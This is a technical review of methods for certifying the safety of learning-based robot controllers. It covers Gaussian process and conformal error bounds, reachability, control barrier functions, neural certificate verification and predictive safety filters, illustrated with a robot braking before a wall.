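Passing a conformance test on recorded data does not prove that future runs will conform. Suppose 20 recorded stops show decelerations between 1.8 and 2 m/s². The smallest error set that contains them allows deceleration to fall up to 0.2 m/s² short of 2 m/s², which gives a worst-case stopping distance of 1.11 m from 2 m/s. If the brakes then wear down to 1.6 m/s², the next stop falls outside the set. True conformance covers everything the robot could ever do, and Lützow and colleagues state that finite data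 cannot certify it.

They prove a weaker result, that with n recorded runs and m scaling factors, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least 1 − m/(n + 1). For 20 recorded stops and one factor, this is about 95%. Higher confidence takes more data. For a pendulum with five factors, 500 runs guarantee 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%, and 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. On recordings from a KUKA industrial arm, the guaranteed average was about 97%, and the model covered about 98% of unseen runs. These runs were only five time steps long, and the guarantee applies to filtered signals.

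The theorem assumes that old and new runs are independent samples from the same distribution. This assumption fails if the brakes wear or the policy starts to drive differently.

### Gaussian process bounds

A Gaussian process gives a bound that is narrow where the robot has data and wide elsewhere. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs should resemble each other. From noisy measurements of an unknown error g, standard formulas then give a prediction μ(x) and a width σ(x), and the bound is

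|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x),

where β is a scaling factor.

Suppose g is the brakes' shortfall at speed v, and the kernel is 0.04 exp(−(v − v′)²/2). The shortfall is measured once, at 1 m/s, as 0.2 m/s² with a noise variance of 0.0004. The prediction at 1 m/s is then about 0.2, with a width of 0.02. At 2 m/s the prediction drops to 0.12 and the width grows to 0.16, because the measurement is less informative there. With β = 2, the shortfall at 2 m/s could be as high as 0.44 m/s², and a robot that allows for this throughout the stop needs 1.28 m to stop from that speed.

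But 2 is only a convention. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a factor with a proof behind it. For λ ≤ 1 it is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the function norm of g, R limits the spread of the noise, and λ is the noise variance used in the regression. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measurements, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails anywhere. In the braking example, with R = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 3.3. The robot must allow 1.67 m to stop if B = 1 and 2.27 m if B = 3.

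Many programs set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead of using the formula. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries a new setting only if its bounds indicate that the setting is safe. On one randomly generated function, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The test functions were synthetic, but the conditions were fairly favourable because the kernel matched the function exactly.

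The weakness of the proven factor is that it depends on B, the bound on the function norm. This norm measures how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel, and engineers cannot look it up or measure it directly. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers cannot currently derive a bound on it from their usual prior knowledge. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as an open problem. The newer method for larger data sets in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) still requires such a bound. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*,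 replace the statistical assumption about noise with a hard limit, but the unknown function must still belong to the kernel's function class.

Estimating the norm from data is risky because a function can spike between two measurements. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites the observation that the norm of a fitted function underestimates the norm of the true one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) instead estimates the norm from how the approximation error converges, which requires extrapolating from the available data.

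Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe prefer to base safety on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change: |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|. If the shortfall changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, and the measurement is accurate to 0.02 m/s², the shortfall at 2 m/s is at most 0.42 m/s² and the stopping distance at most 1.27 m. They argue that such a constant has a clear physical meaning and can come from mechanics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* counters that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. Both points seem right. A constant derived from mechanics is an improvement, but one estimated from data may be too small, because the function could change faster between measurements. Two measurements can show that L is too small, but no number of them can show that it is large enough. The robot would also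 have to collect those data safely before it had the constant.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without smoothness assumptions. The engineer records n model errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. The next error exceeds this bound with probability at most 5% if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely.

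Several recent robot controllers use this idea. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applies it to a seven-joint Franka arm that had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. The controller estimates the current disturbance 1,000 times a second and uses a sliding window of recent data to bound how fast it can change. The arm crossed the wall both with an ordinary control barrier function and with one that used the disturbance estimate without an error bound. With the 90% conformal bound, the arm stayed on the safe side and gave up less room than with fixed bounds.

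The experiment supports the method, but the stated guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A 90% bound at 1,000 steps a second allows about 100 misses every second, so it does not by itself give a 90% chance that a whole run is safe. Exchangeability is also doubtful when conditions change. In a separate tracking test, Liu and colleagues attached a partly filled water bottle to the moving arm, which made the disturbance vary much more, so errors from before that moment are a poor guide to the errors just after it.

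*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adjusts its error bound during operation to keep the rate at which prediction errors exceed it near a target, and notes that guaranteeing zero risk would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. During training, each policy update changes which states the robot visits, so *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) keeps retraining its dynamics model on data from the latest policy.

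### When the policy changes the data

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) measures how badly a calibrated error bound can fail during learning. A Koopman model expands the robot's state into a longer list of features z, chosen so that the next list is approximately linear in the current one and the action: zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ + Buₜ. This makes the safety filter's calculation fast. The filter adds a margin for model error that covers 95% of the errors on held-out runs of the policy that collected the data.

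On new runs of the data-collecting policy, the margin covered about 95% of errors. On policies produced by reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3% for simulated quadrotors and 0.2% for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Coverage tended to be lower the more a policy's actions differed from those of the data-collecting policy.

The cause was a lack of variety in the recorded actions. Suppose the robot always brakes in proportion to its speed, with u = −v, so that its speed falls by 10% in every 0.1-second step. A model in which the brakes work fits these data perfectly, but so does one in which the robot slows down by itself and the brakes do nothing. In the quadrotor data, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The fitted model misjudged the effects of the four motors on vertical speed by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so its estimate for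 the fourth motor had the wrong sign.

Larger random variations in the recorded actions solved most of the problem. Median coverage on trained policies rose to 88–96% for the quadrotor tasks but reached only 64% and 53% for two walking and running robots, probably because the model represents ground contact poorly. Recalibrating the margin without improving the model also restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger, which left the motors too little power to satisfy some of the limits.

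Per-step risks also add up over an episode. To keep the total risk at 5% over 500 steps and four limits, each margin may fail with a probability of only 0.0025% at each step, and a conformal bound that strict needs about 40,000 recorded errors. Kushwaha and Biron had too few recorded errors for any of their cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, so the margin would have been infinite. They withdrew the conformal safety theorems they had published in an earlier version of the study.

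What they certify instead is the finished policy together with its filter:

1. They freeze the policy and list candidate margins in advance, usually from eight times the calibrated margin down to zero.
2. They run 300 new episodes with the first candidate. It passes if at most 8 episodes break a limit that the filter protects.
3. They test the next candidate on another 300 episodes, and continue until one fails.
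4. They keep the last margin that passed.

This procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting a margin whose true risk is above 5% per episode. To make that mistake, it would have to accept the first candidate that is too risky, and the test on new episodes passes that candidate with probability at most 5%. The proof requires no assumptions about the model.

Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate. Each certified policy then ran for 200 more episodes, and the worst broke a protected limit in 4% of them. The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed without one, and 114 passed after the researchers added one. But on the walking robot, the certified margins cut the average return from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly. Only 3 of 10 policies passed on a navigation task in which the robot had to turn before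 it could push away from a wall and the filter looked only one step ahead.

A risk of 5% per episode is high for a machine that works near people. Certifying 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation. The certificate also does not cover training or any limit that the filter does not encode. On one quadrotor task, the robot never broke a protected limit in the main tests but exceeded others, such as speed limits, in 12.6% of time steps.

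All of these results come from simulation and hold only for the conditions tested. With the original margin, a three-dimensional quadrotor that was 5% heavier than expected broke its altitude limit in every episode. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's equations for the normal weight did not help, because the extra weight used up half of the thrust available beyond what hovering requires. Kushwaha and Biron then certified the quadrotor policies on a random mix of normal and disturbed flights, which led to larger margins for the three-dimensional tasks. With these larger margins, between 0% and 16% of the heavier quadrotor's flights were still unsafe.

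## Computing the states from which the robot can stay safe

With a model of the robot and a bound on the model's error, an engineer can work out before the robot moves which states are safe. For the robot and the wall, a state is safe when the spare distance h = d − v²/4 is at least zero. Few robots have such a simple formula, so engineers can compute the largest safe set numerically, or propose a smaller set and prove that the robot can stay inside it.

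### Reachability as a game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe. It treats safety as a game in which the controller picks actions to keep the robot within its limits and the disturbance picks model errors, up to the disturbance bound, to push it out. A controller that keeps the robot within its limits under the worst disturbance also does so under any other disturbance within the bound.

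The method gives every state x a value V(x), the smallest margin to the limit that the robot will ever have if both players play perfectly. For the wall, the margin is the distance d. A negative value means the disturbance can force a collision, so the safe set contains the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

The computation starts from the current margin ℓ(x) and looks one step further ahead in each round:

V₀(x) = ℓ(x),

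Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of (min over w of Vₖ(next state)) }.

Here u is the action and w the disturbance. After k rounds, Vₖ is the smallest margin over the next k steps. The rounds continue until the values stop changing.

For the robot at d = 0.8 m and v = 2 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds and no disturbance, the value starts at 0.8 m. It falls to 0.05 m after five rounds and −0.04 m after six, then settles after ten at −0.2 m, the state's spare distance h. If the disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to 0.4 m/s², the value for a robot moving toward the wall becomes d − v²/3.2. In continuous time, the same recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation.

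A computer usually solves this equation on a grid that covers the state space, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the state has many dimensions. With 101 points per dimension, the grid for the wall problem has 101², or about ten thousand, points. The grid for a robot with ten state variables has 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, and storing one four-byte number for each of those points would take more than 400 million terabytes.

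A coarser grid saves memory but loses accuracy. With 11 points per dimension, a ten-dimensional grid has only about 26 billion points. But if speeds range from 0 to 4 m/s, neighbouring points are 0.4 m/s apart, and the stopping distance grows from 1 m at 2 m/s to 1.44 m at 2.4 m/s. A strict proof also has to account for the numerical error from the grid.

### A quadrotor that checks its own safe set

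In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) combined reachability with a Gaussian process that checks the disturbance bound during flight. They acknowledge that both techniques scale poorly with dimension, although engineers can sometimes split a robot into loosely connected parts and analyse each separately. An on-board controller kept their quadrotor level, so they could model its vertical motion with two variables, altitude and vertical speed. The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m.

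A learning algorithm controlled the thrust inside the computed safe set. At the edge of the set, a safety controller took over and applied the action that raised V fastest under the worst disturbance.

The first experiment fixed the disturbance bound at ±1.5 m/s² and started the learned controller with all its weights at zero. The quadrotor began in mid-air and immediately fell. Near the floor the safety controller commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor slowed down and hovered. After about 40 seconds the learned controller made the quadrotor climb, and after a minute the quadrotor was roughly following its target height, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The quadrotor never crashed, but the interventions slowed the learning because data recorded while the safety controller was flying contained little information about the learned controller's own commands.

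In the second experiment, the system replaced the fixed bound on the disturbance with 95% intervals from a Gaussian process. The first update used 10 seconds of flight data, took about 2 seconds to compute, and produced a safe set that was too large. But after each new measurement, the system also estimated the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lay within the bound. When this probability fell below a threshold, the safety controller took over and kept the quadrotor away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data gave a smaller set, and normal flight resumed.

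In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues introduced an unmodelled disturbance by switching on a fan near the floor while a lighter quadrotor was flying. With the online check, the quadrotor avoided the airflow for the rest of the flight, but without the check it hit the ground repeatedly.

A theorem about the contours of V partly explains this. For any a ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ a form a control-invariant set, so the disturbance bound needs to be correct only along the contour V = a for one such a. Suppose the floor becomes slippery near the wall, but only in states with less than 0.3 m of spare distance. A robot that brakes fully once its spare distance falls to 0.3 m never enters those states, so it stays safe even though its model is wrong there.

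However, it is hard to know which contour to trust. The available numerical methods could compute the joint probability for only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments checked the bound only at the current state. This guarantees only that, with at least the stated probability, the safe action does not reduce V at that moment. The flight past the fan is good evidence that the local check works, but the theorem does not cover the whole flight.

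### Control barrier functions

An engineer can avoid computing V for every state by proposing a function and checking whether it defines a control-invariant set. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the standard definition. A differentiable function h is a control barrier function if it meets two conditions:

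1. Every state with h ≥ 0 respects the safety limit.
2. At every state with h ≥ 0, some admissible action satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh.

The dot means the rate of change over time, and α is a positive number. The general definition allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of αh. The second condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts positive, it stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

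For a robot moving toward the wall, d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate u. The spare distance h = d − v²/4 therefore changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − vu/2.

Substituting this into ḣ ≥ −αh and solving for the action gives

u ≤ −2 + 2αh/v.

At h = 0 this becomes u ≤ −2, which the robot can satisfy only by braking fully. When h is positive, the limit is looser, so full braking still satisfies it. For a robot that is standing still or backing away, h equals d, which is not shrinking, so the condition holds. The spare distance is therefore a control barrier function.

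The choice of α determines how early the robot brakes. At 1.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, h is 0.5 m. With α = 1 per second the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, with α = 4 it may coast, and with α = 8 it may accelerate fully. All three values are safe in continuous time, but with a large α the robot brakes late and hard, which leaves less room for delays or model error.

A real controller holds each action for a short time, so many systems use a discrete version. Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, write it as

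h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

with γ above 0 and at most 1. At 1.2 m and 2 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 1 lets the robot coast for one more step, as in the earlier projection example. With γ = 0.5 it must brake at about 1 m/s². A safety filter can enforce either version with a small optimisation that changes the policy's action as little as possible.

### Why distance alone does not work

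The distance d to the wall does not work as a barrier function, even though the safety limit is d ≥ 0, because the action does not appear in the barrier condition. The rate of change of d is −v, so the condition is v ≤ αd. With α = 5, a robot that needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s can coast at that speed and satisfy the condition until it is 0.4 m from the wall. The condition then fails, and no action can restore it immediately because the speed cannot jump.

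A robot can satisfy a barrier condition at each step and still reach a state where no admissible action satisfies it. Chauhan and Garg describe barrier conditions as myopic for this kind of reason. A function that meets the definition cannot cause this, because every state in its set has an admissible action that keeps the robot in the set. The problem comes from candidate functions that nobody has checked against the actuators' limits. Chauhan and Garg train a policy to satisfy the condition over several predicted steps, which should make such dead ends rarer, but they report measured safety rates, not a proof.

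High-order control barrier functions deal with limits that the action affects only indirectly. For the wall, the action changes the speed, and the speed then changes the distance. The method starts with v ≤ α₁d, the barrier condition for distance, and treats α₁d − v as a new function that must stay at or above zero. Its rate of change does depend on the action. Applying the barrier condition a second time gives

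u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The robot may be unable to brake as hard as this formula requires. With α₁ = 1 per second, the robot must keep d ≥ v, which means a distance of at least 2 m at 2 m/s. At the edge of this set, where d = v, the formula reduces to u ≤ −v for any α₂. The brakes can achieve this at speeds up to 2 m/s. At 3 m and 3 m/s, the formula requires braking at 3 m/s², and the guarantee fails, although the real robot could stop in 2.25 m. The engineer has to cap the speed or choose a smaller α₁, which makes the robot keep an even larger distance.

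### Safety indices and sums of squares

The safe set algorithm, which Liu and Tomizuka published in 2014, uses a function with the opposite sign, the safety index φ. States with φ ≤ 0 are safe, and when φ reaches zero the robot must have an admissible action that stops it from rising. For robots controlled through force or acceleration, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University use an index of the form

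φ = c + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

where d_min is the smallest distance allowed and c, n and k are parameters to choose. The last term raises the index when the robot approaches an obstacle and makes its rate of change depend directly on the action. The exponent n bends the edge of the safe set. The full algorithm takes the larger of φ and d_min − d, so a state that already breaks the limit never counts as safe.

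For the wall, with d_min = 0 and c = 0, the index is kv − dⁿ. With n = 1 and k = 1, the safe states are those with d ≥ v. This is the same set as in the high-order example, and it works only up to 2 m/s. With n = 1/2 and k = 1/2, the index is v/2 − √d, which is at most zero exactly when d ≥ v²/4. These parameters give the largest safe set at all speeds.

Finding such parameters for a real robot requires a search, which researchers call safety index synthesis. The Carnegie Mellon group first used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many parameter values and keeps the best ones. This algorithm tests only sampled states, so it can miss a state where no safe action exists.

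Sum-of-squares programming avoids sampling. It relies on the fact that a polynomial written as a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever another polynomial g is, it is enough to find sums of squares s₀ and s₁ such that

p = s₀ + s₁g.

For the wall, d = (v/2)² + 1 × h. Both (v/2)² and 1 are squares, so h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0, which is the first condition for a barrier function. For the second, full braking makes ḣ zero, so ḣ + αh = αh, a positive constant times h. These two identities prove both conditions for infinitely many states at once. For harder problems, a computer searches for the squares by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The Carnegie Mellon group showed that checking that a safe action exists everywhere on the edge of the safe set is equivalent to a problem of this kind.

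Vertovec and colleagues note that the method generally requires the dynamics, the actions and the barrier function to be polynomial, and that the engineer has to choose which terms the polynomial may contain. If the chosen form is too simple, the method finds no barrier function even if one exists. One standard test problem with only two state variables reportedly has no barrier function of this type below degree 6. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of variables, from 28 for a degree-6 polynomial in two variables to 8,008 in ten.

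### Training a neural certificate

A neural network can represent a barrier function for non-polynomial dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues train theirs on sampled states with a loss that penalises three kinds of error: a low output at a state within the safety limit, a high output at a state outside it, and a state where even the best action violates the barrier condition. They start training with the first two penalties and phase in the third.

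These aims conflict at a state such as 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s. The state is within the limit now, so the first penalty pushes the network's output up. But no action can keep the robot safe from there, so the third penalty pushes the output down. To produce a valid certificate, the network has to exclude such states from the set it certifies as safe.

A low loss on the samples doesn't prove that the network is correct at the states between them, so a second program has to check the network over a whole region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier does this. The engineer chooses a box of states that contains the whole certified set. The verifier must prove that, at every state in the box, either the network's output is negative, which places the state outside the set, or some action satisfies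 the barrier condition. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the verifier only needs to consider the corners of the action limits, which are full braking and full acceleration in the wall example.

The box contains infinitely many states, so the verifier computes a lower bound that holds for all of them. Suppose the robot keeps a distance of v + 0.1 m from the wall, and the verifier must prove that its spare distance, 0.1 + v − v²/4, is positive for all speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. The simplest approach is to bound each term separately. The smallest v is 0 and the largest v²/4 is 1, so the lower bound is −0.9, which is too low to prove the claim. If the verifier splits the range into [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1] and [1, 2], the same calculation gives lower bounds of about 0.04, 0.35 and 0.1. These are all positive, which proves the claim.

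Alpha-beta-CROWN uses straight-line bounds, which are tighter. Between 0 and 2 m/s, v²/4 never exceeds v/2, so the spare distance is at least 0.1 + v/2, which proves the claim without splitting. For a neural network, the program bounds each nonlinear step with straight lines above and below, combines these bounds through all the layers, and splits the box wherever the result is too loose. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

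The verifier gives one of three answers:

- "Verified" means that the conditions hold everywhere in the box.
- "Falsified" comes with a counterexample, a specific state where they fail.
- "Unknown" means that the time ran out before the verifier could decide.

Suppose an engineer overestimates the brakes at 2.5 m/s² and proposes the function d − v²/5. The verifier could return d = 0.8 m, v = 2 m/s as a counterexample. The function is zero there, so the state is supposed to be safe, but even under full braking the function falls at 0.4 m/s. Many systems add such counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again.

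### How far verification reaches

Vertovec and colleagues verified six networks for problems with two to four state variables, taking between 1.66 seconds and 2,147 seconds (about 36 minutes) for each. In the hardest case, the program examined about three million regions. On one problem their method took 1.66 seconds, while dReal, an older solver that reasons about the exact equations, took 635 seconds. On two others dReal did not finish within the time limit. They ran their method on a modest desktop graphics card, so better hardware would shorten its times. But four of the six problems are easier than certifying a robot under actuator limits, because the controller has no action to choose.

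Other recent methods prove safety as part of training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid as soon as training converges. This avoids repeated rounds of training and verification, but convergence is not guaranteed. On one problem with exponential terms, the simplest network never succeeded, even after 10,000 training passes. The difficulty depended more on how nonlinear the dynamics were than on the number of state variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) handles systems with random noise and worked in up to five dimensions, while an earlier method failed at three.

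These sizes are small for robotics. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, one angle and one speed per joint. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies similar certificates for stability, warns that the computation needed for splitting grows rapidly with dimension and can make verification impractical. Neural certificates can work on larger systems even when they haven't been proven correct. The Carnegie Mellon group trained a neural safety index for a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables, and the index kept the system safe in nearly 100% of trials.

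### Proving safety for a fixed number of steps

A proof is easier if it covers only a limited time. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains policies that are provably safe for the first K steps from every state in a chosen starting region. Both the policy and the model of the robot are neural networks, so a verifier can bound where the robot might be after each step.

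Training begins with a policy from ordinary constrained reinforcement learning and proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm divides the starting region into small boxes and computes bounds on where the robot could be after one step from each of them.
2. If the bounds for a box overlap an unsafe area, further training reduces the overlap.
3. The algorithm repeats this for two steps, three steps and so on up to K. It keeps a record of boxes that came close to failing, so that the policy does not forget how to handle them.
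4. For starting states that still fail, it trains additional policies. During operation, the robot uses a policy proved safe for the state in which it starts.

The table compares the results with those of six other safe-learning methods, none of which trains for provability.

| Simulated task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Most steps proved for another method | Average reward | Best average reward of another method |
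|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The proofs covered several times as many steps as those for the other methods, and they reduced reward only slightly, except in lane following. The method also handled a task with twelve state variables, well beyond the neural barrier functions above, but the number of proven steps fell to 15 on that task because the bounds become looser with every step. Wu and colleagues also simulated full episodes of 500 steps from ten million sampled starting states and found no violations, though beyond step K this is evidence from testing, not proof. The proof also assumes that the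 neural model is exact, so applying it to a physical robot would require adding a disturbance bound.

A safety proof that covers only a fixed number of time steps can classify a state as safe even when a crash is already unavoidable. For example, a robot that starts 0.8 m from a wall at 2 m/s and brakes fully does not hit the wall until the sixth step of 0.1 seconds, so a five-step proof would classify its starting state as safe. To cover all later times, the proof must also show that the robot ends in a control-invariant set, such as the set of states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

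## Checking a fallback manoeuvre before every action

A robot that has stopped in front of the wall can stay there indefinitely, and engineers can prove this without a grid or neural network. They can extend this guarantee to a moving robot by letting the policy take an action only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. They don't need to first compute every state from which the robot can stay safe.

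### Why one check per step is enough

At every control step, the safety filter holds in reserve a fallback manoeuvre that it has already verified. When the policy proposes an action, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the state after the action.
2. It simulates the fallback manoeuvre from that state to its end.
3. If the whole predicted path respects the limits and ends in a final safe set, the robot takes the action, and the new manoeuvre replaces the one in reserve.
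4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the manoeuvre in reserve.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts with a verified manoeuvre, such as standing still. If it has a verified manoeuvre at one step, it also has one at the next, either a new one that passed the check or the rest of the old one, which is safe because the filter checked it to the end.

A proof for a fixed number of steps does not show that the robot stays safe after the manoeuvre ends. The manoeuvre must therefore end in a final safe set, and a known controller must keep the robot inside that set. For example, once the robot has stopped, the controller can hold the brakes on.

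Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The policy proposes u = 1. After this step the robot would be 1.295 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s and would need 1.1025 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. At the next step the policy proposes u = 1 again. This would leave the robot 1.08 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s, needing 1.21 m to stop, so it brakes instead. If the policy keeps proposing u = 1, the robot brakes for five steps, until it is 0.495 m from the wall at 1.1 m/s and again has room for one step of acceleration.

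To allow for model error, the filter simulates the fallback with the weakest braking within the disturbance bound. If that is 1.6 m/s², the robot would need 1.38 m to stop after the first proposed action, so the filter rejects it.

A poor fallback, such as one that brakes too gently, makes the robot cautious but not unsafe, because the filter relies only on manoeuvres it has simulated successfully.

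### Model predictive shielding

Osbert Bastani developed this idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). A state is recoverable if a backup policy can take the robot safely from it to a set of states where the robot can remain. The shield uses the learned policy when its action leads to a recoverable state, and the backup policy otherwise. The safety theorem holds for any learned policy.

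*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to robots subject to random disturbances. Its backup policy combines a recovery policy that brings the robot to an equilibrium, for example by braking, with a second policy that keeps it there.

An ordinary backup policy ignores the task, so each intervention can undo progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses a local planner to choose the replacement action. The planner searches for a short sequence of actions that advances the task, using the learned policy's estimates of long-term reward. The original backup policy must still be able to recover from every state in the sequence, so the safety argument is unchanged.

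Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify another source of conservatism in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. The shield blocks an action if the backup would fail after it, even when the policy's own plan is safe. This adds no unnecessary restriction in the wall example, because full braking prevents a collision from every state where one can be prevented. With a less capable backup, it can stop the robot from finishing its task.

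In a simulated hallway, an obstacle as wide as the hallway itself repeatedly passes through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot is safe only in a side pocket or at the goal, and its backup policy drives it to the pocket. Halfway to the goal, the robot may be unable to get back to the pocket in time, so a one-step check rejects the trip, even though the robot could safely continue to the goal and stop there.

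An algorithm called gatekeeper checks many possible times for switching to the backup, up to 10 seconds ahead in this test, and picks the latest one from which the backup still works. It reached the goal and left the policy in control for 87.5% of the steps, while model predictive shielding left the policy in control for 55.3% and never reached the goal. In a highway simulation, the policy was in control for 100% of the steps with gatekeeper and 67.5% with model predictive shielding, because the latter's one-step check triggered lane changes even when the car's own lane was clear.

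Each figure is an average of only five trials, and one of the comparison's authors also helped develop gatekeeper. But Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does. The longer search took 10.9 milliseconds per decision in the hallway when the program tried switching times one after another, but only 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as the one-step check, when it tried them in parallel.

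### Predictive safety filters

In the methods so far, the engineer fixes the fallback in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let an optimiser find one at every step. Their predictive safety filter plans N actions, u₀ to u_N−1, and solves the problem

minimise |u₀ − u_policy|

subject to three conditions:

- Each planned state follows from the previous state and action according to the model.
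- All planned states and actions stay within their limits.
- The last state lies in the final safe set.

The robot executes only u₀, and the filter then plans again. The filter sets u₀ to the policy's action if a safe plan can begin with it, and otherwise to the closest action that can begin one. At 1.295 m and 2.1 m/s, where the simple filter braked fully, this filter would brake at only about 0.2 m/s² and delay full braking until the next step.

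When the optimiser finds no new full-length plan, the rest of the previous plan is still valid, so the filter solves the problem for N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. If this continues, the robot reaches the final safe set, where a known controller takes over.

The shorter the plan, the more the engineer must know beforehand. If the final safe set contains only stopped states, a plan of five 0.1-second steps can slow the robot by at most 1 m/s, so the filter can't certify any state with a speed above 1 m/s. With d ≥ v²/4 as the final set, a single step would be enough, but the engineer would already have had to work out the full set of safe states.

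Longer plans take more computation. For robots with linear dynamics, the numbers of variables and constraints in the optimisation problem grow in proportion to the plan's length. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the computing load as substantial and unpredictable in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the form of the optimisation problem but learn its coefficients by reinforcement learning, and find that about ten solver iterations per step give satisfactory performance.

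A separate calculation can then prove that the learned filter keeps the robot inside a chosen set. This proof requires the linear model, which was not used in training. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, so it may not apply to a filter that stops after ten iterations.

To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively along the plan, because errors build up over time. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees too far. The limits shrank by 2% one step ahead and by about 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. The final safe set contained states in which the pendulum hung within 30 degrees of straight down and moved slowly. The algorithm started with only a little data, from around the hanging position. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached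 the upright position without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the learning policy broke the limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the system safe at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. But they used simulated runs to choose the tightening for the pendulum, so safety in that example depends partly on testing.

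### Choosing among certified plans

A policy can also choose whole manoeuvres instead of motor commands. Suppose the robot stands 2 m from the wall, and each manoeuvre accelerates it at 2 m/s² to a peak speed p and then brakes it at 2 m/s² to a stop. The robot covers p²/4 metres while accelerating and the same distance while braking, so the policy can safely choose any peak speed for which p²/2 ≤ 2, or p ≤ 2 m/s. Every manoeuvre ends with the robot stopped, so if the robot finds no safe new manoeuvre along the way, it can finish the current one.

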